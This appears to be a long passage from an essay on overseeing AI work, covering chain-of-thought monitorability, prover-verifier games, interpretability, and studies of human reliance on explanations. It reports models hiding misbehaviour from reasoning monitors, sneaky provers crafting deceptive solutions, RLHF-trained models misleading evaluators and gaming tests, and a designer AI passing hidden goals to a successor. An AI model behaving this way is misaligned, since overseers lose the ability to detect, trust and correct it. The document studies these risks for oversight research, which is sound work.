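OpenAI found two ways to make models easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one's ability and be much easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. A developer can also ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint meaningfully, and let the monitor read the reasoning behind the reply. The reply alone helped less, which suggests that models reveal more in their reasoning than in what they tell the user. OpenAI describes this result as preliminary.

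The monitor can score well without anyone understanding the work. It checks for a property somebody has named, such as cheating, and could do this very well even if the pharmacist couldn't say why a dose is right or what would change it.

### What training does to the reasoning

Rewarding only correct answers can make a model's reasoning harder to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on human readers in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained an OpenAI model on school arithmetic and rewarded only correctness. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

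OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that human contractors, given 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself carries a different risk. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad thoughts can lead it to hide them while it continues to misbehave. Guan and colleagues also deliberately applied direct training pressure to chains of thought, and their tests detected that this made the model's behaviour harder to monitor.

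This complicates the case for process supervision, in which people reward good reasoning steps. If the hospital's supplier rewards steps that a pharmacist finds convincing, the model learns to write convincing steps, and the text becomes worse evidence of how the model chose the dose. But supervising reasoning might also make models reason more safely, and Korbak and colleagues think a large gain in safety could justify a small loss of monitorability.

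Developers can affect the reasoning without meaning to. The same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to sound reassuring may make the reasoning sound reassuring too. A penalty for length may lead a model to leave out important steps.

In December 2025, the evidence from large training runs was encouraging. OpenAI had followed two runs and found that monitorability increased early on and did not fall materially as reinforcement learning continued. One test seemed to show a decline, but Guan and colleagues later traced it to a statistical error. The test looked for wrong answers that the model gave on purpose. Late in training the model had mostly stopped giving them, and most of the remaining apparent cases were ordinary mistakes counted by chance, which gave a monitor no evidence of intention to find. A stricter filter left too few valid cases for a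 reliable score.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned that two training runs couldn't rule out a decline in monitorability at larger scales. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

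Much of OpenAI's concern came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. But OpenAI reported a fall in its standard evaluations as well, in a system card passage quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI also found Astra better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI had called the lack of this ability reassuring in an earlier article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

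Astra misbehaved less often than Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But a model that behaves better on average can also be harder to check, which makes the improvement harder to confirm. OpenAI concluded that it needs to audit models in ways that go beyond reading their reasoning.

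Changes in model design could also weaken the argument from necessity. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which send information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

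A new design doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with DiffusionGemma, a version that works on many words at once instead of writing them strictly in order. The two were similarly monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually make a model harder to monitor.

Most customers couldn't check any of this themselves. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning. A hospital that used such a model would have to rely on OpenAI to read the original.

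### The price of solutions that people can check

A developer can train a model to produce solutions that are easy to check, instead of hoping that useful reasoning stays readable. Kirchner and colleagues did this with a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power.

First, the prover writes correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers, and the verifier learns to score the correct ones higher. The prover is then trained in two roles. It earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier in the helpful role, and for incorrect solutions that convince it in the sneaky role. The researchers add these new solutions to the verifier's training data, train a new verifier that is harder to fool, and repeat the process.

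In one problem, Aliya is three years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer, the father's age, is 45. An early sneaky solution set out the right steps but gave 5 × 9 as 36. Two rounds later, a sneaky solution got the multiplication right but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which led to an answer of 75 and an error that a reader checking only the arithmetic would miss.

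The reward depends on how far a solution's score is above its group's average. Suppose the verifier scores four solutions in the helpful role at 3, 1, 0 and 0, for a mean of 1. The first is 2 above the mean, so it gets +2 if its answer is right and −2 if it is wrong. The other three didn't convince the verifier enough to score above the mean, so each gets −1 whether its answer is right or wrong.

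Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and much more often correct. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when training rewarded correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the model rewarded only for correctness.

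This loss of accuracy would be serious for a hospital, which would be giving up correct doses for solutions that are easier to check. The experiment is also far from superhuman work, since the contractors could have solved the problems themselves with more time, and the game needs known answers for training. The game worked badly when the verifier was far too weak, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read.

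Kirchner and colleagues suspected that much of the loss in accuracy came from making one text both reach the answer and explain it readably. They suggested letting one model reason without having to be readable and training another to turn its solution into a readable argument. Kim and Lee tried this with small open models. Their solver, trained only for correctness, got 57.0% of school problems right. After a translator rewrote its solutions for a verifier, accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 22.3% in their version of the original game. The loss had almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

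They call the translator faithful because its final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness to the solver's reasoning, because the translator could give an entirely different argument for the same answer, just as mathematicians rewrote OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture. That doesn't matter much for a mathematical result, since a reader who can check the new argument knows why the result holds, however the first model found it. But a new argument is less useful if she needs to know whether a consultant's opinion influenced a dose.

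### Reading the model's internal activity

An overseer might avoid these problems by using interpretability methods, which examine the network itself. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues) proposed a way to find the part of a model's internal activity that the model could put into words.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares language models with the brain. People don't notice the circuits that adjust their posture, but they can describe a plan to go shopping and reason about it. The paper argues that language models also have a small set of representations that they can report and use flexibly, while most of their processing is automatic.

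To find this set, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. In mathematics, a Jacobian records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures how internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", which the researchers collectively call the J-space. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who study consciousness, locate the J-space in a band of the network's middle layers.

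The lens could give the pharmacist a reason to investigate if it showed that "consultant" was active while the model wrote a calculation that never mentioned one. But she couldn't tell from a list of active concepts whether the model had followed the consultant's advice or considered and rejected it. Most of the model's processing also lies outside the J-space.

Researchers can test whether internal activity affects a model's behaviour by changing that activity, as Anthropic did when it suppressed activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, they may not find a simple explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared internal and written evidence in two studies of open models. In the first study, about security vulnerabilities, they found relevant information inside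 the models and evidence that it influenced the output. Yet a monitor that read the text did no better than always guessing the more common answer, even though it had the reference answer. In the second, the models received a hint from an authority. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

Internal methods and written reasoning can each reveal things the other doesn't. *Beyond Training* describes monitoring a model's internal activity as still at the research stage. For now, such monitoring can add a warning or support a suspicion, but it can't give an overseer a complete account of why a model reached a difficult conclusion.

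### What is left for the understanding view

The evidence gives the least support to an overseer who treats the chain of thought as an explanation and approves the work because she finds nothing wrong in it. A stated intention to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the work is sound. Suppose 10% of an AI system's proposals contain a shortcut that the staff would reject, and a monitor correctly clears 95% of the others. If the monitor catches 80% of the bad proposals, a proposal it clears has a 2.3% chance of being bad. If it catches only 40%, the chance is 6.6%, not much better than the 10% before anyone read the reasoning. These figures are invented, but they show why a fall in monitorability matters even when a model rarely misbehaves.

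The understanding view is stronger if it means requiring an argument that people can check without trusting the model's account of itself. A mathematical proof can meet this requirement, and so can a program whose code a pharmacist can follow. Advice on retirement policy usually can't, because it depends on judgements about which evidence to include and how much weight to give it. An overseer has to know what influenced those judgements, and the model's written reasoning may leave that out.

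She can still test the model's stated reasons. If the reason given for lowering a dose is a kidney result, she can change the result and see whether the dose changes. This resembles Lumbroso's test of whether a record of a decision lets someone predict what an agent would do in other circumstances. Her test works even if the model's account is unfaithful, but it covers only the stated reasons and any others she thinks of. She would discover the consultant's influence only if she thought to rerun the case without the consultant's suggestion.

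## Whether explanations help people judge better

A readable and accurate explanation of how an AI system chose each dose would make patients safer only if it led the pharmacist to reject more of the wrong doses or fewer of the right ones. Researchers can measure this effect by giving people an AI system's advice with and without explanations, on tasks with known answers.

### Explanations that made people agree

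*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports such an experiment with 1,626 people. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was mostly positive or negative, and others answered 20 reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. In many earlier studies, the AI was far more accurate than its users, so an explanation could look helpful just by persuading people to copy the AI's answers. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

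One group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short argument for the LSAT. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People working with the AI were right 89% of the time when they saw only its answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting its answer. That difference was not statistically significant, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

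This average combines two effects that nearly cancel out. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations also helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

If a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, explanations change people's overall accuracy by

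a × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − a) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

When a system is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right makes up for a loss of about five points on the cases it gets wrong. At 99%, the same gain makes up for a loss of 99 points. So if the hospital's system is right 99% of the time, explanations could raise average accuracy even if the pharmacists had almost stopped catching its mistakes. To find out whether explanations help with oversight, the hospital would have to look separately at the cases where the system was wrong.

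Asking the pharmacists wouldn't show whether explanations improve their judgment. On LSAT questions, some people saw the AI's answers with explanations written by experts, which included an argument for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. Of these people, 63% called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence figure, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

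### Making answers cheaper to check

People may accept wrong advice because checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. If the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

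The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted:

| Comparison | Estimated difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, no path minus drawn path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium maze, no path minus drawn path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard maze, no path minus drawn path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Hard maze, written directions minus drawn path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
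| Hard maze, bonus of 1 cent minus bonus of 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These differences are on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points. A positive number means people overrelied more in the first condition, and the evidence is clear only where the whole interval is above zero. The drawn path clearly helped on the hard maze, which would have taken a lot of work to solve alone. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route but were no better than no explanation. People also checked more carefully when a right answer earned them more money.

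In a further test, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. But the researchers could add the colour only because they knew where the mistake was, and a system can't mark a mistake for the pharmacist if it hasn't detected it.

### Explanations as a way to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. Only five clearly showed that explanations helped people and AI do better together than either did alone. The explanation let people check the answer in all five of those cases and in none of the other 24. Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a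 successful prediction would be.

An AI might wrongly call a film review positive and highlight the praise for the special effects. The highlighted words may accurately show how it reached its answer, but they can't settle whether the review is positive, because the review ends by calling the film terrible. If someone instead asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says Ulm, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer.

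What people can verify also depends on the exact question. A drawn path can prove that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove there is none. To verify which of three exits is nearest, people would need to see the shortest path to each. In the same way, an explanation may let a pharmacist confirm that a dose is below the legal maximum without showing her that it is best for the patient.

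This conclusion brings the understanding and verification views closer together. An explanation can help people judge, as supporters of understanding say, but it does so by giving them something to check. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider having something to check more important than whether the explanation is faithful. Checking still takes some understanding, which supporters of verification have to accept. A person can't use the drawing without knowing that a path may not cross a wall, and a pharmacist can't use an explanation that cites a kidney result without knowing what the result means.

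The two views still differ about trust beyond a single decision. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual answers and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or predict how well it will perform on new cases. The hospital needs these predictions when it decides whether to keep using the system.

There is also less to gain when people couldn't do the work themselves. If a person can always recognise a right answer, and otherwise solves the problem on her own with accuracy h, her overall accuracy is

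a + (1 − a) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, someone who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 82% with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. For work that nobody on the staff could do, the person's accuracy alone (h) is close to zero. A good explanation then lets the pharmacist reject a wrong answer, but she can only go back to the old calculator or ask for another attempt.

### Training a system to be convincing

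Nobody had trained the simulated AI in the mazes to hide the wall. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a developer who rewards a system for winning people's approval might accidentally train it to do something similar. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train the main model to earn high scores from it.

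Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people who check programs often rely on a few simple tests. Then 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training made the outputs barely more correct, but people accepted many more of the wrong ones:

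| Task | Reward in training | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. They also wrote tangled programs that were wrong but passed all the tests the students wrote for them. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.

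This result is now mainly of historical interest. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could not favour correct answers, only arguments that sounded good.

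Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let both it and the reward model read the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared when they gave the newer model the shortened stories, though the model then learned little. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, so their result doesn't rule out that newer models mislead people.

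Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators can't read everything either. Their paper never mentioned the omission, so they were wrong to present the result as a product of ordinary training. But the faulty experiment resembles Christiano's problem of informed oversight, in which the judge lacks information that determines whether the work is good. It suggests that developers should give the judge that information before they train a system on the judge's approval.

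AI systems can also be very persuasive without any fault in their training. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report that AI is better than human experts at persuading people in written conversation. Winning someone over in a conversation is different from justifying a dose to a trained pharmacist, so this doesn't show how easily AI could convince her of something false. It does make her feeling of being convinced a weaker reason to approve the work. Her odds that the work is sound should change as follows:

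odds after she is convinced = odds before × P(convinced, if sound) / P(convinced, if unsound)

If a system's explanations convince a reviewer of 90% of sound proposals and 30% of unsound ones, her being convinced triples the odds that a proposal is sound. If they convince her of 90% of both, the odds stay the same. When the system under review writes its own explanation, she should therefore rely mainly on the parts she can check against something the system doesn't control, such as a laboratory's record of the kidney result.

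### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The most encouraging evidence that people can understand superhuman work comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't already have.

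The researchers represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, and found candidates by comparing positions reached through its preferred moves with those it would have reached through worse ones. They kept a concept only if a weaker network could learn it from example positions, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people. Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four did better on new positions after studying AlphaZero's choices.

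This is a gain in understanding, because the players had to use an idea in positions they hadn't seen. Four players are too few to show how large the gain would usually be, or how much of it came just from practising on unusual positions. The players learned only a few concepts, far fewer than they would need to check all of AlphaZero's play.

The method probably wouldn't work as well across a wider gap in ability. These players were among the people closest to AlphaZero's level, and Schut and colleagues had already discarded concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn. Their success is therefore little evidence that people could grasp the discarded concepts, which may include some of those that matter most to AlphaZero's strength. Chess also makes teaching easier because a strong program can identify the best move, whereas someone trying to extract new ideas from an AI adviser on retirement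 policy would have no comparable way to check the answers.

### Losing the skill to check

An overseer needs enough skill to use an explanation, and may lose that skill if AI does the work for her. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using AI that points out possible growths. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

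*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. That is 60 fewer such examinations per thousand, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 105. All 19 doctors were experienced.

The fall may have other causes. Examinations were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after, so the patients may have differed, or detection may have changed with the season. The review calls the result an early signal, and six months of data from one country can't support much more than that. Prospective trials can test the effect more directly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran one with doctors at different levels of experience, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence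 in colonoscopy*.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* generalises this worry, arguing against the assumption that people will stay able to oversee AI. People stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work, but they do less of it as the system improves. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that AI drafted may get worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The article is an opinion piece and offers no new data on lost skills, but the mechanism is plausible.

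This is a good objection to relying on results alone, since the hospital's archive of 20,000 prescriptions is useful only because pharmacists once knew enough to confirm them. If they stop calculating doses, they may be unable to build a reliable archive for the next new drug. The objection also applies to the other views, because a pharmacist who reads the system's explanations all day, or judges debates between two systems, isn't calculating doses either.

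The argument is weaker for work that people never knew how to do. The staff never had the ability to devise the new calculator's mathematics, so they cannot lose it. But they could lose the knowledge of drugs and patients that they need to write its specification and recognise a dangerous dose.

The article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The hospital could have pharmacists calculate ten of its 500 daily doses by hand before they see the program's answers. This would keep them in practice, check the program independently, and show whether their own accuracy was falling. The Polish centres could detect a decline only because doctors still did some examinations without AI and recorded what they found.

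## Which tasks allow which kind of oversight

An overseer has to look at the task before choosing between understanding the work, verifying its results and getting help from other AI systems. A hospital can keep its pharmacists in practice because they calculate doses every day and soon learn whether they were right, but officials who raise a country's retirement age may never find out.

### Seven properties of a task

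Relying on results works better when people can specify completely what they want. For example, a program that sorts names must return the same names in alphabetical order. People can't state everything they want from retirement advice, so someone has to read it and look for effects that nobody thought to mention.

Relying on results also requires a check that people can carry out and the system can't influence. If checking the whole work takes too much effort but any single fault is easy to confirm, assisted checking is more useful, because an AI critic can search for the faults. This is often the case with software. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that people can test AI-written changes to a complex program, or have them formally proved, but can't meaningfully supervise them as they happen. Even a program's developers often don't know what a change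 will affect.

If results show within days, people can learn from them before much depends on the work, but when they take decades, people have to judge the reasoning, perhaps with AI critics to find its weak assumptions. People can also try the work and see whether it succeeds if an error would be easy to undo. A company can test a new web page this way because it can restore the old one in a minute, but a city needs good evidence before it builds a dam, which is hard to remove.

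When a task can be repeated, an AI can build a track record and other people can try to reproduce its results. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone quotes the physicist David Sutherland, who considers reproducibility more important than interpretability. Particle physicists can run an opaque program on new collisions and have large committees review the findings. People can't check decisions about a country's next thirty years this way, because they can't rerun those years.

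A system may also gain by deceiving its overseers. If training rewarded it for passing their checks, its test results and explanations are both weaker evidence, and people should prefer measurements it can't influence. Whether the system has this incentive depends on how developers trained it as well as on the task.

Finally, some people have a right to know the reasons for decisions about them. A patient may be content with a drug that works, but someone who is refused a loan may need to know why, however accurate the lender's decisions are on average.

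The table shows how these properties apply to typical cases. It omits deception because deception varies so much with training. The entries are judgements, and unusual cases could differ.

| Task | Complete specification? | Cheap, independent check? | When results show | Can people undo errors? | Do similar cases repeat? | Right to reasons? | Main kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
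| Formal proof | Yes, once experts agree on the statement | Yes, a proof checker | At once | Yes | No need | No | Results |
| Compiler optimisation | Nearly | Yes, comparison with the old compiler | Hours, but rare faults take longer | Mostly | Yes | No | Results |
| Chip layout | Mostly | Yes, simulation | Mostly before manufacture | Not after manufacture | Partly | No | Results |
| New drug | Partly | Independent, but expensive | Months to years | Often not | Yes | Some, so that patients can consent | Results, with later monitoring |
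| Loan refusal | No | Only for loans the lender makes | Months to years | Usually | Yes | Yes | Results for the lender, reasons for the applicant |
| Ten-year forecast | Yes, if the question is exact | Not in time | After ten years | Not once people have acted on it | Rarely | Depends on its use | Assisted checking |
| Advice on national policy | No | No | Years to decades | Partly | Rarely | Yes, for the public | Understanding, with AI help |
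| Design of a successor AI model | No | No | Perhaps too late | Perhaps not | Rarely | Yes, for the public | No single kind is enough |

A compiler optimisation should make the compiled program faster without changing what it does, so the old compiler provides most of the specification. Engineers can test a chip layout by simulation, but they can't correct the chips once they are made, so they should simulate more than they would for software.

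The outcome will provide an excellent check on the forecast, but only after ten years. Until then, AI critics can check whether its sources support it and whether its probabilities are consistent. People can also score the same system on one-year questions, though skill at those may not carry over to ten years. With advice on national policy, people also disagree about aims. Voters who care about different things need to see which aims the advice assumes, because no test can determine which aims to choose.

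### A drug that nobody can explain

Suppose an AI system designs a pill to prevent heart attacks, and no chemist can say why it should work. Researchers recruit 2,000 patients, and a computer randomly assigns each one to the drug or to a placebo, an identical-looking pill with no active ingredient. On average, this makes the two groups alike in age, diet, genes and everything else, including undiscovered causes of heart attacks. If neither the patients nor their doctors know who has which pill, their hopes for the drug can't bias the results towards one group.

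After a year, 100 of the 1,000 patients on the drug have had a heart attack, compared with 150 of the 1,000 on the placebo:

effect = 100/1,000 − 150/1,000 = −5 percentage points

If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large in fewer than one trial in a thousand. Without random assignment, someone would need to know a lot about heart disease to rule out other explanations, such as healthier patients choosing the drug. Random assignment makes that knowledge unnecessary, so doctors can accept the trial's result without knowing how the drug works.

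US medicines law accepts evidence of this kind. *Drug Study Designs*, from the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that a company must show through adequate and well-controlled studies that its drug is effective. Such studies are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, placebo effects and biased observation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010). A company can meet this standard without explaining how the drug works.

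But the trial could easily miss a rare harm. Suppose the drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000. The chance that none of the 1,000 patients on the drug suffers this is

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 90%

If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will lose their livers. Even if one case appeared in the trial, researchers would struggle to tell it from a coincidence. Late harms are even harder to detect, because a one-year trial can't reveal a cancer that takes eight years to develop, however many patients it includes.

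Doctors therefore have to keep monitoring patients after approval, which they do better if they know what to look for. If a chemist discovered that the body turns the drug into something toxic to liver cells, doctors could test patients' livers before anyone fell ill. Regulators can approve the drug without knowing this, but patients would be safer if their doctors knew it.

Knowledge of mechanism matters more when there are too few patients for a trial. In February 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism framework" for treatments tailored to very rare diseases, such as genome editing. The framework would let companies support these treatments with other evidence when a large randomised trial isn't possible (AJMC, 2026). The legal standard for approval stays the same, according to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*. If only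 a handful of children have a mutation, doctors have little choice but to rely partly on knowing what it does and how the treatment corrects it.

The FDA may soon ask for fewer trials of drugs for common diseases. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes an article in which FDA leaders signalled that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default. If fewer patients take a drug before approval as a result, trials will miss more of the rare harms.

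### A loan that the lender refused

A bank's AI system accepts 9,000 of 10,000 loan applicants, and 98% of those accepted repay. This is a good record, but the bank doesn't learn how many of the other 1,000 would have repaid unless it lends to some of them as an experiment.

Suppose it did so and found that 95% of the refusals were right. About 50 people would still have been wrongly refused, and an applicant couldn't tell from the figure whether she was one of them. She may know something the bank doesn't, such as that an unpaid debt in her file belongs to someone with the same name. But she can't use this until she learns that the debt counted against her.

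The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with a similar decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. According to the judgment, the information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good, so the explanation she received didn't match the decision.

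The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and is meant to let people contest automated decisions that significantly affect them. A company can't meet such a demand by handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

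The expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and other scores from the six months before and after hers. The EU Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

For example, the bank could say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She can check the date she moved in without understanding the model, and argue that moving for a job is weak evidence of whether she repays debts. The bank can test the explanation by running her application again with an earlier date.

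The explanation is useful here only if it is faithful. If the bank justifies refusing the loan with a sensible reason it found afterwards, the applicant still can't challenge the actual reason.

Companies may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that objects must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant may therefore have to rely on someone else to check part of the explanation.

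CK's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score from another company can count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. When a loan officer makes more of the decision, the EU's newer AI Act may help. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask what the main elements of certain decisions were and what part an AI system played in them, if no other EU law gives them this right.

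The GDPR may change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on amendments they want to negotiate, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### A model that designs its successor

Suppose a company asks its best AI system to design the next one, which includes writing the training code, selecting the data and deciding what to reward. Engineers could understand the whole design and still not know how the new model will behave, because its behavior will be determined during training.

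Verifying results is difficult too. A company developing a new model can specify a score on programming problems, but not everything it wants the model never to do. The model may recognise tests and behave better in them. The records of earlier models describe different systems, which may all have been incapable of the worst things the new model could do.

Written reasoning may also become less useful from one model to the next, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. This could happen without any deceit if the designing system is rewarded only for performance, because it may then choose a type of network that performs better but writes down less of its reasoning.

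The company could ask other AI systems to criticise the design. But the best critics would probably be closely related to the AI that produced it, and would miss some of the same flaws. If training has also given the designer a goal that its developers would reject, it could pass that goal on to the successor it is designing, and its critics might share the goal. The developers would have difficulty ruling this out, because much of the evidence against it would come from the systems under suspicion.

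Finally, results may come too late. The company can withdraw a model from its customers, but it can't recover stolen copies. By the time the company finds a fault, the successor may have designed another model with the same fault.

A trial can make up for the lack of an explanation of how a drug works. People can't run a trial of the policy, but they can follow an argument about it. Every kind of check is weak for a successor AI system, partly because it may be more capable than anything the checkers have seen.

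The company can still reduce the risk of ordinary mistakes. It can verify parts of the training code, train smaller versions first, and let an outside group keep tests that the designer never sees. The company would learn a lot about the models it tested this way, but less about how the full-sized model would behave with more power than it had in any test.

### What overseers must understand under the AI Act

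The AI Act sets a legal standard for overseers' understanding. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of what people use them for. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
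- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

These duties apply as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate". They don't require anyone to know why each output is right. If the dose calculator counted as high-risk, a pharmacist might fulfil these duties by knowing that it is unreliable for premature babies, what its warnings mean and how to overrule it. This is much less than the understanding view requires for important work.

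When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The law can lift this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control.

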